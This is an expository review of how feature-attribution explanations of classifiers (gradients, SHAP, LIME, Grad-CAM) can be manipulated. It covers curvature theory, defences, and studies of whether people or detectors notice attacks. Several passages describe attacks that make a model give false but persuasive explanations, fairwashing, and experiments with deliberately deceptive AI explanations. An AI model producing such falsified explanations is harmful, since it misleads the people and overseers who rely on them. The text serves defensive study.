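With many features, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, H. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) approximate the change in the gradient after a small perturbation δ as H·δ. This approximation can miss a nearby change in the gradient. The toy model's second derivative is zero at x2 = 0, so H·δ gives a change of zero there. But the slope falls by 2 between x2 = 0 and x2 = π/80, because the curvature increases over that interval.

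Ghorbani and colleagues argue that having many features makes explanations more fragile. A simple example is a model that applies a curved function to a weighted sum of its features. An attacker who changes every feature by ε, each in the direction that raises the sum, moves the sum by ε times the total of the weights' absolute values. If there are d equal weights and their squares add up to 1, this total is √d. With ε = 8/255, the sum can move by about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and by about 12 for a photograph with 150,000 values. The slope of the curved function may be completely different after a change that large.

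In this simple model, every feature's score changes by the same factor, so the heat map's pattern does not change. A deep network contains many such sums, and the pattern changes when their slopes change by different factors. Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments fit the argument, since explanations of small CIFAR-10 images were harder to change than those of larger ImageNet photographs.

### The geometry of a constant score

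*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) describes the same effect geometrically. All the inputs with the same score form a surface, which is a curve when there are only two features. In the loan model, the curve for a score of 0.5 is x1 = 0.5 − 0.05·sin(40·x2). The gradient is always perpendicular to this curve, so it swings from side to side with every wave, even though the score stays the same along the curve.

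Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how far it can swing between two inputs p and q on the surface:

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ λ · D(p, q).

Here n is the gradient rescaled to length 1, λ is the greatest curvature of the surface in the area, and D is the distance between the inputs along the surface. Two inputs that are close in a straight line can be far apart along a winding surface, so their explanations can be very different.

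In the loan model, λ is 80. The distance from (0.5, 0) to (0.45, π/80) is about 0.066 along the line, so the theorem limits the change to 5.3. This limit is useless, because two arrows of length 1 can never differ by more than 2. The actual change is about 1.05. The limit is informative only for distances below 0.025.

For many real networks, the limit doesn't exist at all. Networks built from ReLUs have surfaces made of flat pieces that meet at sharp kinks, where the curvature is infinite. The theorem therefore applies to networks that use a rounded version of the ReLU called softplus:

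softplus(x) = (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βx)).

With a large β, the softplus function is very close to a ReLU, and with a small β it bends more gently. Dombrowski and colleagues show that the curvature is at most β times a constant that depends on the network's weights, so lowering β makes the gradient provably harder to manipulate.

### The first experiments

Ghorbani and colleagues introduced explanation attacks and tested them on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly. They allowed each colour value to change by up to 8 of its 256 levels and required the predicted class to stay the same. The explanation methods they attacked were the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input back through the network. One measure was how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, roughly 2% of the image, stayed in the top 1,000 after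 the change.

Even random changes of 8 levels reduced the average overlap to less than 30% for all three methods, and deliberate perturbations were far more effective. The model's confidence did not change significantly. Integrated gradients were the hardest to manipulate, probably because they average gradients along a line of inputs.

Shifting a heat map by only a few pixels can sharply reduce its overlap with the original, so the drop in overlap after random changes is less alarming than it seems. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random changes did not substantially alter the heat maps' overall shape. Deliberate perturbations, however, could move the highlighted area to another part of the picture. In one example, it moved from a truck to a cloud above the truck.

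Ghorbani and colleagues found the same problem in an explanation method that doesn't use heat maps. Influence functions explain a prediction by estimating how much each training image contributed to it. In a test on 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, after perturbations of the same size, on average only two of the five most influential training images were still in the top five.

Dombrowski and colleagues went further by choosing the false explanation in advance. For each of six attribution methods, they altered 100 random ImageNet images so that each one's heat map matched that of an unrelated image. The network was VGG-16, a standard image classifier. They checked afterwards that the altered images closely resembled the originals, rather than setting a fixed limit on the perturbation. The heat maps closely resembled their targets, and the predicted class never changed. The median change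 in the network's output was only about 0.001, too small for someone monitoring the model's confidence to notice. They obtained comparable results with three other networks and on CIFAR-10.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a way to measure the problem. They look for the nearby input x′ whose explanation differs most in proportion to its distance from x:

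L(x) = max ‖g(f, x) − g(f, x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

This is a local Lipschitz estimate. A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. For the toy model's gradient, the estimate within a distance of 0.1 is about 58 at (0.5, 0) and 80 at (0.5, π/80). There is no ideal value, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the estimates to compare methods. They could evaluate only 40 to 200 inputs for each estimate, so they may well have missed the worst cases.

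One study compared seven attribution methods on a classifier of handwritten digits, and also tested LIME and SHAP on tabular data. All seven were sensitive to small changes in the input. Methods that run the model on altered inputs, such as LIME, were generally less stable than gradient-based ones. The study also included a few ImageNet photographs. A ResNet's predicted probability for a picture of a bull mastiff was 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 afterwards, but the two gradient heat maps looked very different.

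### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of the early attacks required the network's weights. In 2025, *eXIAA* showed that an attack can work with only the predictions and explanations a system returns. Its changes to ImageNet photographs disrupted explanations from gradients, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP much more than random noise of comparable strength did. The effect was greater for a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, than for a ResNet. The tests covered a wide range of strengths, including changes that people could see, so not all of the largest effects came from imperceptible changes.

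*On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) measured how well joint attacks work on undefended classifiers. The experiments used ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM explanations and an L∞ limit of 8/255. The attacker had full access to the model and wanted a wrong prediction and a heat map showing a square. The attacks caused every image to be misclassified and produced an acceptable square for 99.3% of the images. The standard for an acceptable square was based on seven people's judgements of a sample of heat maps. Explanation attacks have not become harder since 2017, at least on models without a defence.

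### Why removing features gives different results

Curvature matters less for Shapley values and other methods that remove features and compare the model's outputs. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that these attributions can only change quickly if the model's output can. For Shapley values, with missing features drawn from the reference data regardless of the known ones, the change in the attributions is at most

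2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖,

where d is the number of features and L is the steepest slope of the model's output anywhere. A similar guarantee for the gradient depends on how fast the slope itself can change.

The faster, lower ripple shows the difference. It leaves L unchanged at about 2.24, because the maximum slope for x2 is still 2.

| | Original ripple | Ten times faster and lower |
|---|---|---|
| Change in x2 | 0.039 | 0.0039 |
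| Change in the gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Change in the Shapley values | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Lin and colleagues' limit for Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.025 |

A perturbation a tenth of the size changes the gradient just as much, but changes the Shapley values only a tenth as much.

The limit is loose, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, because it depends on the steepest slope anywhere and grows with the number of features. For the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, 2√d is about 111. The limit is also weaker if missing features take only values that are plausible given the known ones, because a small change to the known features can then change both the output and which values are plausible.

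This theory seems to conflict with Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's finding that methods such as LIME were less stable than gradients. The conflict may arise partly because they tested LIME and SHAP on random forests, whose outputs jump between values, so no finite L exists. A small change to an image can also move the edges of LIME's patches, which the theorem doesn't cover. LIME's random sampling can also give different results for the same input, while the theorem's main version assumes exact calculation.

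### What counts as a robust explanation

Researchers use "robust" and "stable" in several ways. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% stability for its model's explanations, meaning that repeated runs on the same input give the same explanation. The toy model's gradient is also 100% stable in this sense, but it is still easy to manipulate.

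Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, build their definitions from two parts. One part restricts which pairs of inputs to compare:

- only inputs within a distance δ of each other;
- only inputs with the same predicted class;
- both, or no restriction at all.

The other part limits how much the explanations in each pair may differ. They may have to be identical, to differ by at most ε, or to differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. (The definitions allow rescaling, so only the relative importance of the features counts.)

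A system is robust around x if this limit holds for every permitted comparison with x, and it has general robustness if the limit holds for every permitted pair of inputs. General robustness is therefore a global property, even though the explanations are local, and a single pair that violates the limit disproves it.

Robustness around individual inputs does not readily establish general robustness, because explanations can be robust over different distances at different inputs. Suppose the lender accepts a change of up to 0.5 in the gradient for x2, without rescaling. The explanation at (0.5, 0) stays within this limit when x2 changes by up to about 0.018, but the one at (0.5, π/80) does so only up to about 0.0063. The distance certified for the first applicant could therefore be too large for the second.

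The toy model has a single distance that works for every input, about 0.006, because its second derivative never exceeds 80. A model with a kink may have no such distance. For example, the score x1 + max(0, x2) has gradient (1, 0) when x2 is negative and (1, 1) when it is positive. An input with x2 = 0.1 keeps its explanation under any change smaller than 0.1, but if x2 = 0.001, a change of just over 0.001 can alter the explanation. Inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the kink, so no positive distance works for all of them. Testing thousands of inputs would not reveal this unless some were very close to the kink.

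Requiring identical explanations for all nearby inputs is also too strict. If the features can take any real value, a chain of small steps links any two inputs, so every input would need the same explanation, which would be useless as a local one. Izza and Marques-Silva use such a chain in their objection to global robustness.

Robustness can even help an attacker who wants to hide a wrong prediction behind a normal explanation. If nearby inputs must have similar explanations whatever their predicted class, an adversarial example will keep an explanation much like the original input's. Noppel and Wressnegger conclude that defences against different attackers can require conflicting properties.

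### Is the explanation or the model to blame?

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the heat maps for the original and altered inputs differ because the network itself is fragile, so their attacks do not show that explanation methods are broken. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both inputs.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation should stay roughly constant near the input to be valid there. However, they accept that the right standard depends on the explanation's purpose. A developer looking for bugs may want to know about every pixel that affected the output, including erratic background noise. Someone trying to understand the subject matter needs to know which features the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

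According to Noppel, feature attributions can be forged because they have to approximate a highly non-linear model and don't match it exactly.

Running the model on changed inputs can help settle the dispute. At (0.5, 0) in the loan model, raising x2 by 0.001 raises the score by 0.002. At (0.5, π/80), the same increase has almost no effect. The gradient predicts both results, so the explanation changed because the model's behaviour changed. If the model had responded the same way at both inputs, the explanation method would have been at fault.

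Another test changes the input without changing the model's outputs. Dombrowski and colleagues describe earlier work that added a constant to every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel it out. Some methods still produced different explanations, which the model's fragility can't account for. The plain gradient stays the same under this change, but methods that multiply the gradient by the input give a different result.

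It also matters whether the changed behaviour affects realistic inputs. Photographs make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem from geometry to show that a model's behaviour on realistic inputs does not determine its slope in directions that lead away from them. Two networks could give the same output for every photograph and still have very different gradients. If an attack changes only the part of the gradient that points away from realistic inputs, the explanation is accurate about the model but of little use for understanding how it handles real photographs.

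Ghorbani and colleagues are right about the plain gradient, because it is by definition the model's slope at that input. It is wrong to treat it as a description of the surrounding area. Their argument is less convincing for DeepLIFT, which they also tested, because its scores are not just slopes that can be checked this way. Such methods need the tests above before anyone can say what is at fault.

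### Smoothing and averaging

One defence, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over the neighbourhood of the input by adding random noise to many copies of it. With normally distributed noise, this average can be calculated exactly for the loan model. The table shows the attribution for x2 at x2 = 0 and at x2 = π/80.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 2 | 0 |
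| 0.01 | 1.85 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0007 | 0 |

With enough noise, the attack has almost no effect, but the explanation no longer shows that the score is sensitive to x2. That may be acceptable to someone who only cares about large changes in x2, but it would mislead an applicant who wants to know what a small change would do.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a general limit on how much the smoothed gradient can change between two inputs: the distance between them, multiplied by the model's steepest slope and divided by twice the standard deviation of the noise. Unlike Lin and colleagues' limit, this one does not grow with the number of features. For the loan model and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the distance is multiplied by about 11, compared with 80 for the plain gradient.

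SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 runs of the network for each explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues replace the ReLUs with softplus units, with β around 1, when they compute the explanation, which takes only one forward and one backward pass. In their tests, this worked about as well as SmoothGrad, and both defences made explanations substantially harder to manipulate, even for an attacker who targeted the smoothed version.

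Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, object that the softplus method explains a different network from the one that made the prediction. This is a serious problem for anyone who needs a faithful account of the model. Rieger and Hansen instead rescale the heat maps from several explanation methods and average them. An attack on one method often fails to transfer to others, so the average should change less.

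They also argue that the average is more accurate. Suppose that the true importance of a pixel is 0.3 and two methods give it 0.2 and 0.6. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, or 0.05 on average. The averaged score is 0.4, which has a squared error of 0.01. The squared error of the averaged score is never larger than the methods' average squared error, but it can be larger than that of the best method. The argument holds only if a single true explanation exists, which is doubtful when methods measure different things.

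In Rieger and Hansen's tests on five ImageNet classifiers, the average of several methods' explanations identified relevant parts of the image at least as well as the best single method. For ResNet101, the average scored 81.1, compared with 77.8 for the best single method. Rieger and Hansen also report that the average was much more robust to attacks. Baniecki and Biecek attribute this kind of advantage to attackers targeting a single method. Attacks can still transfer between similar methods, and an attacker who knows which methods are in the mixture can target the average directly. The defender also has to run every method, which takes more computation.

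### Penalising curvature

Developers can also train the model itself to be less curved by penalising large second derivatives. This avoids explaining one network with another. Noppel and Wressnegger describe versions that penalise the size of the whole Hessian or only its largest eigenvalue, which measures the curvature in the most curved direction.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The Hessian has more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and over 22 billion for a photograph with 150,000 values, so in practice developers have to approximate it. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, requires less computation and limits both the slope and the curvature. Lin and colleagues found that networks trained with more weight decay had more stable Shapley values on both wine-quality data and handwritten digits.

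In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) also focus on training rather than the explanation algorithm. They use curvature to analyse how stable attributions are, and combine adversarial training with smoothing of the network's intermediate outputs.

### Certified explanations

A certificate proves that a particular explanation is safe within a stated distance of the input, which none of these defences necessarily does. For a ReLU network, a program can find the distance from the input to the nearest kink. The gradient is constant up to that distance, so no smaller perturbation can change it. In the model x1 + max(0, x2), an input with x2 = 0.3 would get a certificate for any change smaller than 0.3.

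This certificate covers only the gradient. It may also hold only very close to the input, since it ends at the nearest kink even if the gradient hardly changes there. A second approach runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and guarantees, with high probability, that a certain number of the most important features will stay near the top of the ranking. It allows small changes in the explanation but needs many runs.

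Both approaches certify one input at a time, so they don't establish general robustness. Noppel and Wressnegger say that providing guarantees for methods that don't use gradients is an open problem. They also warn that even the results for gradients may not carry over to the heat maps people see, because software often takes absolute values and combines the colour channels.

### Adversarial training

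Adversarial training was developed to protect predictions, but it may also help explanations. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) proves that, for one simple attack on the prediction, the perturbation points exactly opposite to the gradient explanation. If the explanation changes between nearby inputs, the best direction for an attack changes too. The model could then be vulnerable in many directions, and adversarial training would need more rounds to cover them. The paper proposes a defence called ATEX, which trains the model to give stable explanations.

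Hahnemann and colleagues compared ATEX with several other defences in their tests of Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10. They used three standard forms of adversarial training (PGD-AT, TRADES and MART) and extended each to train on attacks against explanations as well. They also tested RAR, which penalises differences between the explanations of original and attacked images, and CRC, which does the same for original and randomly changed images.

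| Defence | What the model trains on | Training time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, TRADES and MART | Ordinary adversarial examples | 91–96 |
| Extended versions of these three | Attacks that also target the explanation | 589–607 |
| RAR | Attacks that also target the explanation | 612 |
| CRC | Random changes | 120 |
| ATEX | Changes at right angles to the gradient | 757 |

Ordinary adversarial training was very effective against attacks on explanations. It outperformed dedicated defences and took about a sixth as long as the extended versions. It also protected against types of attack and false heat maps that the defender hadn't anticipated. ATEX and CRC did little to protect predictions. Models trained with them were right less than 10% of the time on ordinary adversarial examples, compared with more than 40% for the standard forms of adversarial training.

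All the defences lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5 to 22 percentage points. The original models were right at least 91.57% of the time, so the larger losses would be hard to accept in most applications. Stability alone is a poor measure of success, because a model that gave every image the same heat map would be perfectly stable. Hahnemann and colleagues therefore also measured how far each defence changed the explanations of unaltered images.

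The experiments cover only one small dataset, one network design and one explanation method, because training on explanation attacks takes so much computation. The researchers expect the results to hold for larger models but haven't tested this. Grad-CAM depends on the activations in a late layer as well as on gradients, so ordinary adversarial training may protect it better than a plain gradient explanation.

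## Can people or detectors notice an attack from the explanation?

No defence stops every attack, so it matters whether anyone would notice one that succeeds. People who see only the altered input usually can't, because the change is too small to see. If they also see the predicted class and its explanation, they can check these against each other and against their own judgement. Vadillo and colleagues' framework helps work out which attacks would survive these checks. They wrote it largely from the attacker's side, but a defender can use it as a list of attacks to worry about. It is conceptual, and they report no experiment that tests it.

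Two examples illustrate the framework. In the first, a model that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles is given a photograph of a melanoma. In the second, a model assesses a loan application that the lender should refuse, because the applicant has heavy debts and would not repay. Before any attack, the models get both cases right, and the explanations highlight the melanoma's uneven dark edge and the applicant's debts.

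### When people see only the prediction

An ordinary adversarial example makes the first model label the melanoma "harmless". A dermatologist who recognises the melanoma will see that the model is wrong, and the attack does no damage if the dermatologist can overrule the model.

Dermatologists also make mistakes. If this one thinks the mole is harmless but the model correctly classifies it as melanoma, the disagreement might prompt a second look. An attacker can prevent that by making the model classify the mole as harmless too, which Vadillo and colleagues call a human error confirmation attack. The dermatologist can't detect this attack by comparing the prediction with their own judgement, because the two agree. A loan officer who has overlooked the applicant's debts is vulnerable in the same way.

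A person can also notice an error without noticing an attack. Classifiers make mistakes on unaltered inputs, so a doctor who overrules a classifier has no particular reason to suspect that somebody caused the mistake.

### When people also see the explanation

People can check an explanation as well as the prediction, but an attacker can also use the explanation to persuade them. The table shows what an attack could produce in the two examples.

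| Case | Photograph of a melanoma | Application that the lender should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Right class, wrong explanation | "Melanoma", highlighting healthy skin | "Refuse", citing employment history |
| Wrong class, explanation supports it | "Harmless", highlighting an evenly coloured part of the mole | "Approve", citing a steady income |
| Wrong class, explanation fits the true class | "Harmless", highlighting the uneven dark edge | "Approve", citing heavy debts |
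| Wrong class, explanation fits neither class | "Harmless", highlighting a hair at the edge of the picture | "Approve", citing the applicant's postcode |

When the predicted class is right, people have little reason to question the explanation. A doctor would probably notice if the heat map highlighted healthy skin. A false explanation that cites employment history is harder to notice, because employment history is a reasonable ground for refusing a loan. An applicant who was actually refused because of debts might then spend a year in a steady job without paying any of them off. An attacker could also make a fair lender look discriminatory by attributing the refusal to the applicant's religion, or hide real discrimination behind a respectable reason.

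Vadillo and colleagues consider an attack that produces a wrong class and an explanation supporting it to be the most direct extension of ordinary adversarial examples. Because the explanation agrees with the class, only someone with independent knowledge of the mole or the applicant can object. They note the paradox that an expert who would have rejected the prediction alone may accept it once an explanation justifies it.

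If the explanation fits the true class instead, the dermatologist will agree that the dark edge is the important part, which may increase confidence in the model. But a dark, uneven edge is a reason to suspect melanoma, so it contradicts the label. The attack is hard to notice only if the explanation fits both classes. Heat maps are prone to this because they show which pixels are important but not how the model used them. A map that covers the whole mole fits either diagnosis. In the loan application, a large mortgage could count against the applicant as a debt or in their favour as a sign that another bank trusted them.

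An explanation that fits neither class is the easiest to notice, because nothing about the case adds up.

### Expertise, time and purpose

A patient who photographs the mole with a phone app has no expertise, so any of these attacks could work. The same is true of many loan applicants, since lenders often keep their criteria secret. A family doctor who can't diagnose a melanoma may still know which parts of a mole to look at, and so would notice a mistake if the heat map highlighted healthy skin, but not if it highlighted an evenly coloured part of the mole. People can also be experts on only part of a case. An applicant who has had the same job for ten years would be surprised to see employment history given as the reason for a refusal, but wouldn't know the real reason.

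According to the framework, experts should notice everything except ambiguous explanations. This is true by definition, because Vadillo and colleagues define a highly expert user as someone who will realise that the class or the explanation is wrong. Real dermatologists and loan officers may not meet that definition.

Experts cannot stop an attack if they have no time to intervene. If a lender approves loans automatically within seconds, nobody reads the explanation before the money is paid out, so the attacker only has to make the model predict the wrong class. Vadillo and colleagues give self-driving cars and the mass filtering of online content as examples. Even experts who notice the error may be unable to correct it if the organisation gives the model's decision more weight than its staff's, as can happen with credit risk.

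The purpose of an explanation determines which errors do harm and who is likely to look for them. A wrong explanation harms a refused applicant who relies on it to learn what to change, even if the refusal was correct. A clinic that uses the model only to decide which patients to see first may never look at the heat maps of correctly classified melanomas. A developer debugging the model would want to catch every case in the table.

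### Experiments with false explanations

Experiments suggest that people are poor at noticing a wrong label when it comes with a supporting explanation. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) trained a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative and used Grad-CAM to highlight the words that supported the label. Each participant saw 25 reviews, some with the network's actual label and others with the opposite label and the words that best supported it. The researchers changed only the label and the explanation.

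Schneider and colleagues recruited 200 people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the classification was correct. They excluded people who answered too quickly or always gave the same answer, which left 140 people and 3,500 answers. The average rating was 3.74 for the actual labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but very small, and on average people leaned towards accepting even the reversed labels.

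This result is strange because anyone who read a review could tell whether the critic liked the film. It may reflect inattention as much as persuasion. The network also classified only 87% of reviews correctly, so unless the researchers excluded its mistakes, some of the reversed labels were correct, which would narrow the gap.

In a newer study, *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested explanations in ordinary language. They gave 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions, each with an AI system's answer and an explanation written by a language model. Ten of the answers were correct and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

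Participants based their trust on the explanation in about 65% of cases. Their average trust was then 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, which is not a significant difference. Across all ratings, trust was about 0.37 points lower for wrong answers, so people had some ability to tell the difference. When they relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones. Knowledge seems to have made people trust correct answers more, without making them much more suspicious of wrong ones, since 4.47 is barely lower than 4.53. Even so, Fan and colleagues treat these results as evidence that knowledge protects people.

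The subject also made a large difference:

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

In medicine and business, the subjects closest to the melanoma and loan examples, people trusted wrong answers more than correct ones. They also trusted wrong answers more on hard questions, by about 0.2 points, but much less on easy ones (3.69 compared with 4.98). This fits the framework's emphasis on expertise. However, the participants were students and online workers, and Fan and colleagues caution that professionals may react differently.

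Neither study included people who saw the false label or answer without an explanation, so neither can show how much the explanation contributed. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) included such a group. In its experiment, 1,192 people rated their belief in true and false news headlines before and after an AI system classified the headlines. The researchers randomly assigned people to see deceptive classifications either alone or with deceptive explanations. Deceptive systems that gave explanations were more convincing than honest ones.

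Professional training does not reliably help people notice errors from explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial in which hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw heat maps, the loss was 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement. The heat maps showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. In the framework's terms, these were wrong predictions with explanations that should have revealed the error, but 226 clinicians who saw such explanations mostly failed to benefit.

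Explanations sometimes help clinicians. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of medical research, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two.

### What people make of misclassified images

Unlike the experiments above, which used false labels, false answers or biased models, *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017) showed people adversarial examples. The perturbations lowered a ResNet-101's accuracy on 20 classes of ImageNet photographs from 77.31% to 7.96%. Five online workers looked at each altered image with the network's predicted label and said whether the label was relevant to the image. In one version they saw the whole image, and in the other only the eight patches that LIME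 ranked as most important.

The workers accepted 22.01% of the network's predictions when they saw the whole image and 30.80% when they saw only the patches. Stock and Cisse conclude that explanations reduce the harm from adversarial examples, because the network's answer makes more sense to the user. But the explanation also made attacks harder to notice, because people were more likely to accept a label that the attacker had caused.

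The pictures that fooled people fit Vadillo and colleagues' point about ambiguity. One showed a jeep with a red cross, which the network labelled "ambulance" after the attack. The explanation highlighted the cross, a sensible reason for that label. In other pictures, hiding all but a few patches removed the context that would have shown that the label was wrong. A heat map over the whole photograph would keep that context visible, so it might mislead people less.

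Heat maps did help in an experiment reported in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021). The experiment used natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that a network confidently gets wrong. The 160 participants predicted which of two classes the network would choose. For the natural adversarial images, the two classes were the true one and the network's wrong answer.

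Folke and colleagues' statistical model implies that a typical participant without any explanation predicted the network's answer for about 26% of these images. People mostly assumed that the network would classify the images as they did. With heat maps, the figure rose to about 49%, which is still no better than chance with two options. The heat maps seem to have made people doubt the network without reliably helping them recognize when it was wrong. On images that the network classified correctly, the heat maps slightly reduced the accuracy of people's predictions, from about 97% to 95%.

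### Can a heat map show where the attack is?

Even if people can't tell that an image is adversarial, a heat map might show an investigator which part of it the attacker changed. *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* (Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer, 2019) tested this by confining each perturbation to one region of a photograph. The researchers made 608 adversarial examples from 112 photographs, and the network Inception v3 misclassified every example as a wolf spider. They measured how well the most important pixels in an explanation overlapped with the altered region.

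The researchers compared the plain gradient, LIME and guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. All three located the altered regions clearly better than a random choice of pixels would. When the researchers ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 3 for each explanation, LIME had an average rank of 1.36, guided backpropagation 2.06 and the plain gradient 2.58. The plain gradient's last place is slightly surprising, since the attack used gradients.

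These results are about locating an attack that the investigator already knows about. All three methods highlighted pixels outside the altered region, and a heat map of an unaltered photograph highlights some region too. A dermatologist who sees a bright patch on one side of the mole can't tell whether it contains a perturbation or the part of the mole that most influenced the model's prediction. Many attacks change pixels all over the image, so there is no single region to find.

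### Automatic detectors

A detector is a program that classifies inputs as normal or adversarial. Attributions may help because a perturbation that changes the prediction often also changes the pattern of attribution scores, in ways a person would not notice but a program can measure.

Some detectors summarise the attribution scores for a single input. ML-LOO removes one feature at a time, records how much the output changes, and flags the input if these changes are spread unusually widely. Other detectors are classifiers trained on the attributions of normal and adversarial inputs. Those based on SHAP signatures use Shapley values for units inside the network. In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a detector on images together with their heat maps. They report that it performed well, and that detectors trained on strong attacks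 also worked well on weaker ones.

Schneider and colleagues built detectors for a related attack, which changes the reported label or explanation but not the input. The detectors received the text, the label and the explanation. When the manipulation was slight, their accuracy rarely exceeded 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. When it was strong enough, their accuracy was above 90%, far higher than that of the participants in the same study. However, the detectors had learned from examples that the researchers had labelled as honest or deceptive, and a real defender may not have such examples.

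High accuracy in a balanced test can also be misleading when attacks are rare. Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 photographs, of which 10 are adversarial, and its detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of normal images. The detector will raise about 509 alarms, only 9 of them real, and staff would probably soon ignore its warnings.

All of these detectors rely on the attack changing the explanation. They are therefore less effective against joint attacks that keep the original explanation, such as those in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2020).

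### What a global explanation could add

A person looking at one heat map has little to compare it with. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which heat maps helped people learn about some of the features a network was sensitive to, but did very little to help them predict its output for new images. It recommends looking beyond explanations of single instances.

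A small study of radiologists suggests that local and global explanations expose different errors. Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, asked ten radiologists to judge how far lung cancers had spread, with the help of a simulated AI system. Local explanations in the form of heat maps helped them notice when the system had missed or misidentified a lesion. Global explanations helped them notice faulty rules, such as one that relied too simply on distance from the main tumour. However, some radiologists thought an explanation was poor when it had actually exposed a flaw in the system. Only one radiologist changed a diagnosis after seeing an explanation, so the study is better evidence of what radiologists noticed than of whether explanations improved their decisions.

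A global explanation alone would not show that one photograph is suspicious, but it could provide a standard for comparison. The clinic could record the heat maps for thousands of ordinary photographs in each class and compare each new heat map with them. A "harmless" label based on a hair at the edge of the picture would then stand out. A detector trained on normal attributions already contains such a record, but in a form that is hard for people to read.

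The record would not help if the false explanation looked genuine. A heat map on an evenly coloured part of a mole is what one would expect for a harmless mole. The explanation attack on the toy loan model produced an application that another, honest applicant could have submitted. It changed the gradient for x2 from 2 to 0, but ordinary applicants have gradients everywhere between −2 and 2, so neither value is unusual. The new Shapley value, 0.048, is close to the maximum, but about one applicant in six has a value of at least 0.043.

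Comparing many inputs is more promising when the system itself produces false explanations. Suppose two loan applications are identical except for the applicant's sex, and the lender approves one and refuses the other. If both explanations give sex a score of zero, they must be leaving out its effect on the decision. Schneider and colleagues prove that such a pair is enough to detect the omission, although suitable pairs may be hard to find in real data.

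They also developed a method that doesn't need matching pairs. It trains 35 reference networks to imitate the decisions that the suspect system reports, then checks whether the system's explanations differ more from theirs than theirs differ from one another. In tests on film reviews, it reliably detected manipulation that multiplied each attribution score by a random factor between 0.2 and 1.8, but could miss weaker distortions. No method of this kind can detect a perfectly consistent falsification without some knowledge of the subject. For example, if a system always swaps "melanoma" and "harmless", along with their explanations, only someone who knows what a melanoma looks like can tell.

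A record of normal explanations must also be trustworthy, because anyone who can alter the photographs or applications used to build it can change what counts as normal.

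## Can global explanations be manipulated too?

Global explanations can also be manipulated, but by different methods than local ones. Altering one input barely changes an average over thousands of inputs, whereas someone who controls the reference data or the model can change a global explanation completely. Even without changing either, someone can publish a misleading summary that matches the model's outputs but omits the features that determine them.

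### Changing the reference data

Take a model with two features that outputs 1 when x1·x2 is positive and 0 otherwise. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, use it to show how much partial dependence depends on the reference data. With every x1 set to 1, the output is 1 exactly when x2 is positive, so the partial dependence at x1 = 1 is the share of the data with a positive x2. If x2 is spread evenly from a to b, with zero somewhere in that range, this share is

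PD1(1) = b/(b − a).

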